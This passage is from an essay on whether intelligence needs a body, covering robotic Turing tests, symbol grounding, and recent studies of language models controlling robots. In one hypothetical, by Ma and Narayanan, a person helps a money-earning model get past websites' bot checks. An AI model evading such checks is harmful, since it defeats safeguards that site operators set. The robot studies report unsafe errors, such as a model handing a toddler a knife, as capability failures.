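Harnad's choice of T3 over T2 also relies on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines a computer program that corresponds in Chinese so well that no Chinese speaker ever suspects a machine. He then imagines taking the computer's place, though he knows no Chinese. When a message arrives, he follows a rule book, written in English, that tells him which characters to send back, and the people writing to him receive good replies. Because he does everything the computer did without understanding any Chinese, Searle concludes that the computer didn't understand it either.

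Searle's Chinese room argument relies on the fact that the same program can run on very different hardware. Those who think the mind is a kind of computation hold that the hardware doesn't matter. But if running the right program were enough for understanding, anything that ran it would understand, including Searle. He can therefore avoid the other-minds problem by taking the system's place and reporting that he understands nothing.

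According to a common objection, the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rule book, he would be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders suggest that his head would then contain a second mind that does. Harnad grants that this is logically possible but sees no reason to believe that memorising rules would create a second mind.

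Harnad then applies the same argument to whether a robot can see. A robot that behaves as if it sees must have sensors, which turn patterns of light into some other form, such as electrical signals or symbols. For the argument to work, Searle must do everything that happens inside the robot and still not see. If he receives only the symbols that come out of the cameras, he has left out part of the machine, so his failure to see doesn't show that the whole robot can't see. If he also does the cameras' work by looking at the objects himself, he sees them. Harnad concludes that the Chinese room works against T2 but fails against T3.

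Searle had already considered a robot version of his Chinese room in 1980. In this version, some of the characters he received came from the robot's camera and some that he sent out moved its limbs, but he said he would still understand nothing. Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, replies that Searle is only a component in the robot's control room, while the test concerns the whole robot. The robot can raise its right hand and hop on its left foot when told to in Chinese, but Searle could not follow that instruction himself. Schweizer does not extend this defence to a program that only types, because such a program can't recognise a hamburger or go and find one.

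The failure of Searle's argument removes one reason for denying that the robot understands anything, but, as Schweizer also points out, it does not prove that the robot does.

### Symbol grounding

If handling symbols is not enough for understanding, something has to connect the symbols to what they stand for. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem and compares it to learning a language from only a dictionary. Every definition consists of more words the learner doesn't know, so looking them up never explains what any of them mean. To understand them, the learner has to know from experience what some of the words refer to.

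Harnad's solution is to build up from the senses. A system first learns to pick out categories of things by their visible or tangible features, and its basic symbols are the names of those categories. It can then combine these symbols, just as a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. Harnad thinks the effects of grounding would run through the whole system, so a camera would be more than an accessory to a machine that does its thinking elsewhere.

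Harnad also suspected that a machine could not even converse properly without this grounding. Many species act skilfully without language, but he knew of none that has language and cannot act. He found it hard to imagine a machine talking sensibly about objects indefinitely if it knew of them only from hearsay. Searle had argued that a program could produce perfect Chinese without understanding any of it, but Harnad doubted that a program could produce perfect Chinese without grounding.

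### Hauser's objections

The philosopher Hauser (1993) objected in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that the Total Turing Test is far stricter than the way people judge minds. We say that a dog wants to go out without expecting it to be able to talk. In his view, we use partial Turing tests, looking for the abilities that go with a particular mental capacity. A test that required every human ability would exclude all animals and might exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Taken literally, it would exclude everyone, since no individual can do everything that people can do.

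Harnad thinks researchers should explain the normal case before they turn to exceptions such as disability. Hauser doubts that there is a normal case, given how widely abilities vary among people and other animals. Harnad believes that every creature with a nervous system has a mind, and in 2001 he allowed each species its own ladder of tests. This is reasonable as long as failing the human test proves nothing. But Harnad also suggested that a detectable difference from humans might be evidence against consciousness, which would seem to count against a dog.

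Hauser also finds a contradiction in Harnad's claims about evidence. Harnad says there is no evidence that anyone else has a mind, yet he recommends T3 as a better test than T2. Harnad replies that T3 is better evidence that engineers have reproduced human abilities, because a robot gives the judge more chances to notice a difference than a pen-pal does. He treats the claim that the machine also has a mind as a further assumption, and thinks we have no better basis for it than behaviour. Hauser has the stronger case if evidence means anything that makes a conclusion more likely, because Harnad is confident that his nine friends have minds and gives only their behaviour as a reason.

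Another objection is that Harnad faces a dilemma. If he is right that nothing can converse like a person without human physical abilities, then a good typed conversation already shows that the machine has those abilities, and the robot test is redundant. If he is wrong, a machine could have full command of language without them, and failing the robot test would not be evidence about its language.

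Harnad accepts that if he is right, only a machine capable of T3 will pass T2. He thinks T3 would still be worth running, because engineers would have to build the physical abilities anyway and should test them directly. If he is wrong and a program passes T2 without grounding, he relies on Searle's Chinese room argument to conclude that the program has no mind and that T2 gives the wrong answer for it. His position is consistent, but this second part depends on Searle's argument being sound.

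Hauser rejects the Chinese room argument, but he argues that if it works against programs that converse by typing, it also works against robots. He uses the example of blindsight, in which people with certain brain injuries can correctly answer questions about objects in front of them while reporting that they see nothing. Searle could do the work of a robot's cameras in the same way, without any experience of seeing. If unconscious seeing is real seeing, then Searle may also understand Chinese unconsciously, and his argument fails against both the typed test and the robotic one. If only conscious seeing counts, the argument works against both.

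Harnad's reply, which does not discuss blindsight, is that Searle's method works only on a program, which anyone can run, and that a robot's body is not a program. If so, we can learn nothing about the robot from what Searle experiences while using his own eyes, with or without blindsight. This is a better argument than the original one about looking at the objects. However, it answers Searle only by making the robot's inner life impossible to inspect, which is no reason to think the robot has one.

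### What a community can create

Schweizer makes the opposite complaint to Hauser's, that the Total Turing Test is too easy. In *The Truly Total Turing Test*, Schweizer (1998) objects that the test examines how individual machines fit into languages and customs that people have already invented. Inventing them is part of the evidence for human intelligence, so he wants to know whether machines of a given kind could do the same. A community of these machines would start with only what humans had around them before language, and would have to develop its own language and culture.

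Part of the 2012 version depends on externalism, the view that what a word means is partly determined by things outside the speaker's head. Most people cannot reliably tell gold from chalcopyrite, a mineral that resembles it. Their word "gold" still refers to gold because they belong to a community that deals with the metal and includes experts who can identify it. People can likewise talk about Madagascar without having been there. A robot that leaves the factory with English already installed has no such connections. Schweizer concedes that it might acquire them after years among people, but its words would then get their meaning from a community that machines like it did not create and perhaps never could.

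He gives another example that does not depend on externalism. In it, an artificial neural network learns English well enough to pass the Total Turing Test, but a whole society of such networks could never have invented a language. It would seem odd to call the network's abilities fully equal to ours. Chess programs are similar, since people invented chess and wrote the programs that beat them at it.

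Schweizer has found a real difference between humans and such machines, but it is less clear that a test of an individual should include it. No living person invented language either. Schweizer answers that humanity as a whole has already passed, and that intelligent Martians with their own culture would have passed too. Two machines with identical abilities could therefore receive different verdicts because of what others of their kind had done. The test would also be very hard to run. Humans developed their languages over many generations, so ten unproductive years in a robot colony would prove little. And any system trained on human writing has already been given much of what the test would require it to invent.

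Schweizer's labels are easy to confuse with Harnad's. Schweizer calls the typed test 2T, the robot test 3T and his own test 4T. The first two correspond to Harnad's T2 and T3, but the fourth is a different test. A machine reaches Harnad's T4 when its internal workings match a person's, while Schweizer's 4T concerns what a community of machines can create, regardless of their internal workings. In 1991 Harnad called the internal test the TTTT, which could be mistaken for an abbreviation of Schweizer's title.

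### Artificial animals and lifelike androids

Later proposals put a body into the test for more practical purposes. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) wanted AI research to learn more from brains, and thought that language was the wrong focus. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, whereas animals have been evolving movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years. They inferred that matching animals is most of the work towards general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. At the time, no machine could effectively fetch a chess set from a shelf, lay out the pieces and move them during a game, although programs could beat anyone at chess.

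Zador and colleagues' embodied Turing test compares an artificial animal with a living one of the same species. The artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real one's. A tester might see whether an artificial beaver can build a dam, or whether an artificial squirrel can jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. Scientists already have detailed recordings of the movements and behaviour of many of these animals, and Zador and colleagues propose using them as the standard, so that scoring could depend on measurements instead of one judge's overall impression. In 2023 they thought no system was close to passing.

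Hauser's worry about animals does not apply to this test, because a beaver has to match only other beavers. French's point about the seagull still applies, because an excavator could build a better dam than any beaver and still fail the test.

The artificial animal can be a robot or have only virtual embodiment. Zador and colleagues allow simulation because researchers can run it at scale, and they expect engineers could later transfer successful virtual animals to robots. Harnad would consider this difference crucial, since he points out that a simulated aeroplane doesn't fly. A beaver simulated entirely inside a computer has no real sensors, so it would again be open to Searle's argument.

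The Multimodal Turing Test is for androids, robots built to look human, and it starts with appearance. Strathearn introduced it in 2019 in *Can machines think?* to find out whether people can tell an android from a living person. Strathearn and Ma give the full procedure, which has four five-minute stages, in *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence*. The judge sits in the same room as a robot and a person, who are separated by a solid screen.

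At first the judge only looks at the players, comparing details such as skin, hair and wrinkles. The judge then tells each player to smile, frown or wave. The human player sets off recorded motor sounds while moving, so that noise doesn't give the robot away. In the speech stage the judge tries to guess which animal each player is thinking of, and rates the voice and mouth movements, not the quality of the answers. A hidden person may speak for the robot. The robot must operate entirely on its own only in the last stage, when the judge questions both players about one topic from a prepared list.

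The robot passes if at least 30% of judges choose wrongly or cannot decide. It can therefore pass even if 70% identify it correctly, which does not fit the stated aim of making robots that people cannot distinguish from humans.

Engineers can also test one feature at a time, such as by comparing a robotic mouth with a human one. Strathearn hoped this would show which feature makes a robot unsettling, which a comparison of whole bodies would not. He expected that an eye and a mouth that pass separately would also pass together, provided they look as if they belong to the same body. That seems doubtful, because a natural face depends on coordination, and a convincing eye could still blink at the wrong moment. Movement also remains difficult. In a 2026 experiment that showed people only the motion, robots were still clearly less humanlike than humans, according to Paper Notes' *Towards Motion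 Turing Test*.

| Test | Candidate | Standard | What counts | Does appearance count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Turing Test | A robot | A person | All verbal and physical abilities | No |
| Schweizer's 4T | A community of machines | Humanity | Creating a language and culture | No |
| Embodied Turing test | A robotic or virtual animal | A living animal of that species | Physical skill and other behaviour | No |
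| Multimodal Turing Test | An android | A person | Looks, movement, speech and conversation | Yes |

The Multimodal Turing Test is a poor measure of intelligence, though it may well help people who build androids. A good waxwork could pass the first stage, which a highly intelligent robot in a metal case would fail.

### What ChatGPT's success shows

Large language models have made Harnad's doubts about ungrounded conversation hard to maintain. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) discusses the problem at length with GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. He describes its verbal capacity as the kind that T2 requires, without objecting that nobody has tested such a model for a lifetime. He also says that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by it. But he maintains that GPT-4 does not understand, the position he had prepared in 2001 in case an ungrounded program proved able to converse.

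Harnad thinks GPT-4 has no grounding at all. He compares it to a dictionary, whose words mean something only because the people who wrote it knew what the words referred to. He calls the model parasitic because its words depend in the same way on the experience of the people who wrote its training text. A human reader can learn what an unfamiliar word refers to from the model's explanation, because the reader already knows the words in the explanation from experience. The model lacks that experience, so it cannot use the explanation to ground its own words.

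Harnad and his colleagues also worked out how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others from a dictionary. They treated the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, and looked for the smallest set of words that would be enough. Mathematicians call this a minimum feedback vertex set, because removing those words breaks every circle of definitions. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", the reader has to know one of them beforehand, but it can be either. For a whole dictionary, the smallest set contains about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work.

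A learner would not need direct experience of everything it can talk about. A robot that had learned the right thousand words by interacting with the things they name could in principle learn the rest by reading. Harnad insists that the direct experience must come first, and that a machine with only words can never begin to learn what they mean. He suggests that the language model does so well without grounding because human language contains regularities that become useful only in enormous quantities of text. He presents these ideas as hunches, and they don't yet explain the model's performance.

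Language models have gone a long way towards settling Hauser's dilemma. If a program can converse like a person without any physical abilities, then conversation is not evidence of those abilities, and a robot test is not redundant. Whether the program understands what it writes is a separate dispute. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) reports that some people take passing the Turing test as a sign of thinking, while others deny this because of Searle's Chinese room argument. Harnad still needs that argument to rule out understanding in a system that only handles text. Someone who rejects it, as Hauser does, can agree that ChatGPT has never seen or touched anything and still hold that it understands.

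## Whether intelligence depends on having a body

Harnad wants a robot test because he thinks words get their meaning through the senses, while Zador and colleagues want one because they think most of intelligence lies in perceiving and moving. Both tie intelligence to a body, but evidence for one view would not necessarily support the other. The claim that intelligence depends on having a body can mean at least four things, which lead to different tests.

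### Four kinds of dependence

A system might need a body to acquire intelligence. Turing's idea of giving a machine sense organs and teaching it English fits this view. The claim concerns how the system learned, so the test can still be typed. If the claim is true, a system that never had a body will fail any demanding typed test, so the tester does not need to inspect its history. If such a system passes, either the claim is false or the system benefited from bodies indirectly.

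A system might also need a body to use its intelligence. This is true almost by definition for physical skills such as carrying a tray, so testing those skills requires physical tasks. A stronger claim is that all thinking, even about algebra, depends on the body while it is happening. People who reason well after becoming paralysed are a problem for this claim, although their bodies still breathe, digest and often feel.

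Harnad's answer to the symbol grounding problem is roughly that a system's symbols might mean nothing unless it has a body. If he is right, a machine could give any number of good answers without showing that it understands them. A tester would have to find out how the machine's words connect to things.

A body might be necessary only for human-like intelligence. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish this from human-level intelligence. A human-level system matches people's accuracy, while a human-like system also shows similar errors, uncertainty and disagreement. They gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, and on average the people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. A machine that gave every official answer would have scored higher than these people without answering much like them. So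 a test of human-likeness needs to compare the machine's answers with the spread of human answers, as French's judge does, and a machine that failed might still be highly intelligent.

### Dreyfus on knowing what matters

Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known philosophical case for the body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he reissued twenty years later as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He criticized programs that store facts about the world and apply rules to them. Almost any fact could matter in a real situation, so such a program needs a rule for picking the relevant facts, then another rule for deciding when that one applies, and so on without end.

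Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and habits already make some things stand out. To a thirsty person with hands, a cup looks like something to pick up. He took much of this from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described perception as a kind of bodily readiness. Someone who strokes silk expects it to feel smooth and moves the hand to bring out the smoothness. This readiness also carries over from one part of the body to another, so a person who has learned to write on paper with the fingers can write on a blackboard with the whole arm.

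This was a strong argument against hand-written rules, but language models learn from examples which facts usually matter. Dreyfus had considered learning networks by 1992, and argued that a network would generalise as we do only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours. This is a weaker objection, because a machine might generalise differently from us and still generalise well.

### Brooks on using the world as its own model

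Brooks criticized the same kind of program from an engineer's perspective in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He thought researchers had been doing the hard part themselves. A program might start with the statements that people can sit on chairs and stand on them to reach things. The researchers who wrote those statements had already worked out what matters about a chair, while a robot has to start from an image full of shadows and partly hidden chair legs.

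Brooks built robots that connected sensing to action in layers. One robot had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its lowest layer moved it away from nearby objects and worked without the other layers. A layer above chose a new random direction about every ten seconds, and a further layer made the robot head for distant places. The higher layers could override the lower ones, but no central program kept a map or a plan. To locate an obstacle, the robot sensed it again, which Brooks described as using the world as its own model.

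Brooks's argument favours testing complete machines in ordinary surroundings, because a simplified setting may remove the problem that intelligence solves. It gives less support to the idea that all intelligence works as his robots do, and Brooks listed as an open question how complex behaviour could become without central representations. Dreyfus later objected that the robots responded only to fixed features that their designers had chosen, so they never had to work out what was relevant. This implies that, even on Dreyfus's view, giving a machine a body is not enough to make it intelligent.

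Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, apply similar reasoning to language models and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people across a broad range of tasks. They argue that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. To plan a route, for example, a system must know which routes are feasible, given the headroom and how much weight the floor can bear. They also think most discerning researchers would accept that a system has general intelligence only after it had operated a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled, real-world conditions. This prediction may be right, but it concerns what would persuade researchers, and a system could have an ability for years before it persuaded anyone.

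### A machine that walks without a controller

A walking machine from 1990 shows how a body can produce behavior that an observer might credit to a brain. The engineer Tad McGeer described it in *Passive Dynamic Walking*. It walked down a gentle slope on two legs, with an extra outer leg to stop it falling sideways, and no computer controlled its steps. Small motors lifted the feet to keep them from scuffing the ground, but gravity powered the walking. A later version had knees that bent on their own.

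The leg on the ground behaves like an upside-down pendulum, so the hip rises over the foot and then falls forward. Meanwhile, the other leg swings forward like an ordinary pendulum. Its length and the position of its weight determine how long the swing takes. If the designer chooses these well, the swinging foot lands in front in time to catch the falling body.

The speed also corrects itself, which a simplified model can show. Treat the legs as stiff spokes with all the weight at the hip. Let v be the speed of the hip just before a foot lands, β the angle between the legs, h the height the hip loses with each step and g the acceleration due to gravity. Then

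vₙ₊₁² = vₙ² cos²β + 2gh

The cosine comes from the landing. The hip was moving in an arc around the old foot and now has to move around the new one, so the part of its motion directed along the new leg is lost in the impact. The term 2gh is what the hip gains by coming down the slope. When gain and loss balance, the speed settles at

v* = √(2gh) / sin β

With legs one metre long and 30 degrees apart, on a slope of 3 degrees, h is about 2.7 centimetres and the hip reaches about 1.5 metres per second. A push that speeds the machine up also makes it lose more energy at the next landing. Each step leaves 75% of the difference in v², so after ten steps only about 6% remains. The machine corrects its speed without a sensor or a program, though an engineer could get the same result by using both.

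A passive walking machine might score highly on a test of how steadily it walks, but its steadiness comes from its legs and the slope it walks down. The body's contribution is less obvious in a powered robot. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described a robot that used small motors to walk in a similar way on level ground. It used about as much energy as a person, relative to its weight and the distance covered. They estimated that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controlled its joints much more tightly, used around sixteen times as much. To find out how much of a skill comes from the controller, a tester has to run different controllers in the same body and the same controller in different bodies.

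McGeer's machine cannot turn, stop or climb stairs, and it has no goal. It supports the claim that physical skill resides partly in the body, but it gives no reason to think that arithmetic requires a body.

### The case for grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs grounding and that a body is only one way to get it. They think defenders of embodiment have noticed something important but wrongly call it embodiment. They collected five published definitions of intelligence and concluded that a system would satisfy all of them if it had motivation, could predict what comes next, understood cause and effect, and learned from experience.

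Motivation requires a system to treat some states as better than others. A program that has learned only which symbols tend to follow which has no basis for such a ranking, so the values must come from outside the symbols. Biologists and philosophers have often traced these values to the need to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a very hard, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex digital world could provide another such goal.

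They think prediction is the only one of the four that needs no grounding. They cite Jones and Bergen's results as proof that statistics from enormous amounts of text are enough to predict language extremely well.

To understand causes, a system has to act and see what changes. The environment must respond consistently, but it can be made of files and websites. Learning from experience also requires feedback about which results were good and a way to get more of them. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that mastered chess and Go through trial and error, and to language models trained on people's ratings of their answers.

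They illustrate the position with a language model that must earn a set sum of money in a fixed time. It can browse the internet, write and run code, and keep notes in files. A cooperative person transfers money and gets the model past the checks that websites use to block bots, but contributes no ideas. The model might sell small programs, compare what each kind of work earns, and do more of whatever pays best. It would show all four abilities without a robot body.

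Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world", so their money-making model has no body. But the model senses and acts in an environment with stable rules, which is most of what supporters of virtual embodiment ask for. Tan and Jaiswal explicitly allow a body in a virtual environment, although they want its experience to resemble a person's. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a browser counts as a kind of body.

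Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence also leaves out what Dreyfus and Brooks cared about most, since none of its four abilities is a physical skill. When critics object that a system without a body would lack physical intuition, Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, so a digital agent doesn't need it. By that standard a Go program might count as intelligent, because it has a goal and learns from the effects of its moves. They try to narrow this standard by requiring that the reward relate to usefulness in the real world, but that requirement fits awkwardly with their use of Go as an example of learning.

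"Grounding" is broad here too. Ma and Narayanan accept people's ratings of answers as enough, whereas Harnad wants a system that can pick out the things its words refer to. Ma and Narayanan also leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. If it can, requiring grounding excludes very little. These problems affect their argument against needing a body less than their argument for needing grounding, because the former requires only one possible system that has no body and is clearly intelligent.

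They also answer the objection that every computer is a physical object, by arguing that the same program gives the same results on different hardware and that the hardware is therefore not part of the computation. This is a good answer for a program that proves theorems, but it does not work for McGeer's machine, which would fall over if someone moved the weight in its legs.

### Experience borrowed from writers

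Language models seem to refute the claim that a system needs a body to acquire intelligence. The usual reply is that people with bodies wrote their training text. Tan and Jaiswal give the example of asking whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. Any explanation of the answer ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without getting ill. A language model can give the right answer because of what those people wrote.

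The reply is historically true, but it replaces the claim that each intelligent system needs a body with the claim that somebody in its tradition must have had one. Collins already allows a speaker with a minimal body to borrow from a community in this way. People do it too, since a chemist relies on thousands of experiments that other chemists performed. If a person can know from borrowed experience that arsenic is poisonous, it is hard to see why borrowing should disqualify a machine's knowledge. Harnad answers that the chemist can connect the words to things and the machine can't, which is the separate claim about meaning.

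The reply also risks explaining any result, because its supporters can credit a model's successes to the people who wrote its training text and blame its failures on the missing body. A more useful version predicts that models should be weak on what people write about least, such as how hard they press a doorbell. The poor match on movement that Xu and colleagues found fits this prediction, although they tested models that are now old.

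Programs that learned Go entirely by playing against themselves are a better counterexample to the claim that intelligence depends on having a body than any language model is. They studied no human games, so they took nothing from human experience except the rules. They show that a system without a body can become highly skilled in a narrow field on its own, but no system has yet acquired general knowledge of the world that way.

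### Abstract problems

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, depend on embodiment as well as on language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. Mathematics offers some evidence against any general claim that such achievements require a body. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the AI company Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Its language model Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, and worked largely on its own for 11 days.

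No robot took part, so a system can do very advanced reasoning without a body of the kind Brooks had in mind. The proof is weaker evidence about how a system can acquire that ability, because Claude learned from the writings of human mathematicians. People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so only the complete computer-checked version was new.

### Language models in control of robots

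Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) used a simple wheeled robot in *Butter-Bench* to isolate the model from the machinery. Their company, Andon Labs, had language models drive it around an office on errands connected with delivering butter. The models could take photographs, look at a map, send messages and give commands such as driving a set distance. In one task, the robot had to notice that the person it was looking for had moved, and ask where they were. Each model tried each of the six tasks five times.

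The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the attempts. Three people averaged 95% when they operated the same robot remotely through a web page, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building. No model ever detected that the person had gone. Since people succeeded with the same wheels and camera, the hardware cannot explain the gap. Sharrock and colleagues found several causes. Some models misread images, some got lost, and others left before anyone had confirmed taking the butter.

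Sharrock and colleagues saw models make basic visual mistakes, such as failing to tell stairs from ramps. One model drove closer to photograph some stairs and went over the edge. A supporter of embodiment could argue that people see well because they have spent their lives moving around and handling what they see. These mistakes cannot confirm this, because better training on images might fix them without any change to the body.

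These models are now more than a year old, and results have changed quickly since. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, June 2026) repeated an experiment in which Anthropic employees without robotics expertise had programmed a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed four tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera, in less than 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for a human team using an earlier Claude model and 361 minutes for a team without Claude.

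Claude could not get the robot dog to push a beach ball home accurately. People managed this with a hand controller after some practice, watching the ball and correcting each push. The same people failed when they tried to write a program to do it automatically, though a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. The difference between Claude and the people using the controller therefore seems to have as much to do with steering in the moment as with having a body.

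GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and presented as a general-purpose model, was a larger step. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. A month later, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reported that the model completed 737 of 800 simulated tasks that require remembering earlier events (92.1%, compared with 90.5% for humans). The comparison with humans is less direct than in Butter-Bench, because the people used different controls and the simulation paused while the model computed its actions.

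Real robots proved harder. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports one full success in 33 early trials of an official test that the researchers did not complete. The most thorough study so far, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), put the model in control of eight real robots without training it on any of them. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, 9 of 23 trials of navigation and search, and none of 11 attempts to insert a plug.

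*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) tested three leading models on 25 realistic simulated jobs, and they completed none. On an easier set, the best model had a success rate of 32%, and success fell as the robots had more joints to control.

A model can also know the right thing to do and still not do it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) described six everyday situations to five Claude models in text, and the models nearly always responded well. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke mistakes, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but the results show that a text test can overestimate how well a model will behave with a body.

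### Reasoning, perception or hardware

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to find out why such models fail. In its ten kinds of task, a simulated robot in a kitchen must discover something, such as where an object is or how a container opens, before it can finish the job. The best of six leading models, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 23.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2%. *RoboQuest* also traces the failures of three models to the first mistake the model did not correct.

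| First unrepaired mistake | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never obtained the evidence it needed | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Had the evidence but decided wrongly | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Chose a suitable action but failed to carry it out | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Disturbed something else in the process | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Most failures in RoboQuest happened before the robot's physical skills became the problem. The models often had a closed drawer in view many times without opening it. When Liu and colleagues supplied the hidden information and tested the physical skills separately, the same three models succeeded 72% to 81% of the time. However, the scoring attributes some failures of perception to reasoning. The researchers counted evidence as available if it was visible in any camera image, so they classified a misread label as a wrong decision.

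*RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. About 80% of the leading models' failures happened after the robot had touched the object. In one case a lid ended up 6 millimetres off centre when the limit was 2, and the camera images barely showed the difference. Three models pushed a button past its 3.5-millimetre travel with forces of 70 to 138 newtons, roughly the weight of 7 to 14 kilograms. The models may have pressed too hard because the robot gave them no force feedback, and a person operating it through the same cameras might do the same. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models lack knowledge people rarely write down, such as how hard to press a button.

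RoboQuest hides information on purpose and RoboUniverse-10K demands precision, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that robot failures have no single general cause. Reasoning and perception are also hard to separate within a model. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that models estimated the positions of objects more accurately when they reasoned more, as they did when given sharper images. It attributes much of their skill with robots to this spatial perception.

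The trials with eight real robots show most clearly how much the result depends on the body. When GPT-6 Astra tried to put a flower into a vase using a one-armed robot, the mouth of the vase was out of the wrist camera's view, and the model dropped the flower beside the vase. With a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera had a view of the opening, and put the flower in. With one pair of robotic hands, the model failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After people wrote some basic grasping movements for it, it succeeded in all three attempts.

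The kind of command a model can give also affects its score. In simulation, the same model succeeded 18% of the time when it could give directions and distances, but only 10% when it had to set the angle of each joint. The machinery may also fail to carry out a command fully. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), simulated arms covered on average only 64% to 72% of the distance the models had commanded. A tester who sees only the final score could mistake any of these effects for a difference in intelligence, just as an observer might credit McGeer's machine with a sense of balance.

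Slowness is a weakness of the model itself, and most simulations hide it by pausing while the model thinks. On a real humanoid robot, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single trial with an object took more than an hour. When the researchers let a simulated kitchen keep running, the model correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg once it had set. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred. Such a delay would not matter in a mathematical proof, but cooking an egg requires acting at the right moment, so a physical test that pauses for the model leaves out part of the skill.

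### Learning to act in a virtual body

Training in simulation can transfer to real robots, which suggests that physical skill does not have to come from a physical body. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tested a model that had practised only in simulation, with a simulated robot that differed from the real one used in the test. On the real robot, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, which involved lining up blocks with a set square and picking up various objects. The same model without the training succeeded in none, and a version trained on other simulated tasks succeeded in 7.

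Thirty trials on two kinds of task are a small sample, but an increase from none to 18 is too large to attribute to chance. The model acquired a physical skill through virtual embodiment alone. Ma and Narayanan could take this as support, since a digital environment was enough for the learning. Brooks could point out that people first had to build real-world physics into the simulator, and that the model still needed a physical arm to move a physical block.

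## Telling human from machine by gaze, timing and movement

Robot experiments usually score how well a machine does a task, such as turning off a burner before an egg burns. In a nonverbal Turing test, a judge instead tries to tell a human from a machine by gaze, movement, touch or timing alone. This test measures how humanlike the machine seems, so the result doesn't show whether it is good at the task.

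Most of these tests hide the players' appearance about as thoroughly as Turing did. The judge sees the same animated face, or holds the same robotic handle, whether a human or a machine controls it. The judge can therefore identify the machine only by how it moves or responds. The tests differ in how freely the judge can test the player, and some lacked either a human player or a machine player.

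### Gaze

In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues (2011) replaced the Turing test's conversation with glances. A participant looked at a virtual character's face on a screen, and a grey square appeared on each side of it. An eye tracker registered which square the participant looked at, and 350 to 600 milliseconds later the character looked at either the same square or the other one. After six of these exchanges, the participant pressed a button to say whether a person or a computer had controlled the character's eyes.

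The 128 volunteers thought that in some rounds the eyes belonged to another person, who sat about four metres away behind a room divider. That person was working for the experimenters, and a computer controlled the eyes in every round. The eyes followed the volunteer's gaze from zero to six times out of six, and each volunteer had each of these seven levels eight times.

Pfeiffer and colleagues wanted to separate two properties of the character's behaviour. Congruency is how often it looks where the participant looked. Contingency is how regularly its response depends on the participant's, whichever way it goes. If k is the number of times the character followed, simple measures of the two would be

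congruency = k / 6

contingency = |k − 3| / 3

A character that always looks the other way has a congruency of 0 but a contingency of 1, because the participant can predict each of its moves. One that follows the participant's gaze three times out of six has a contingency of 0.

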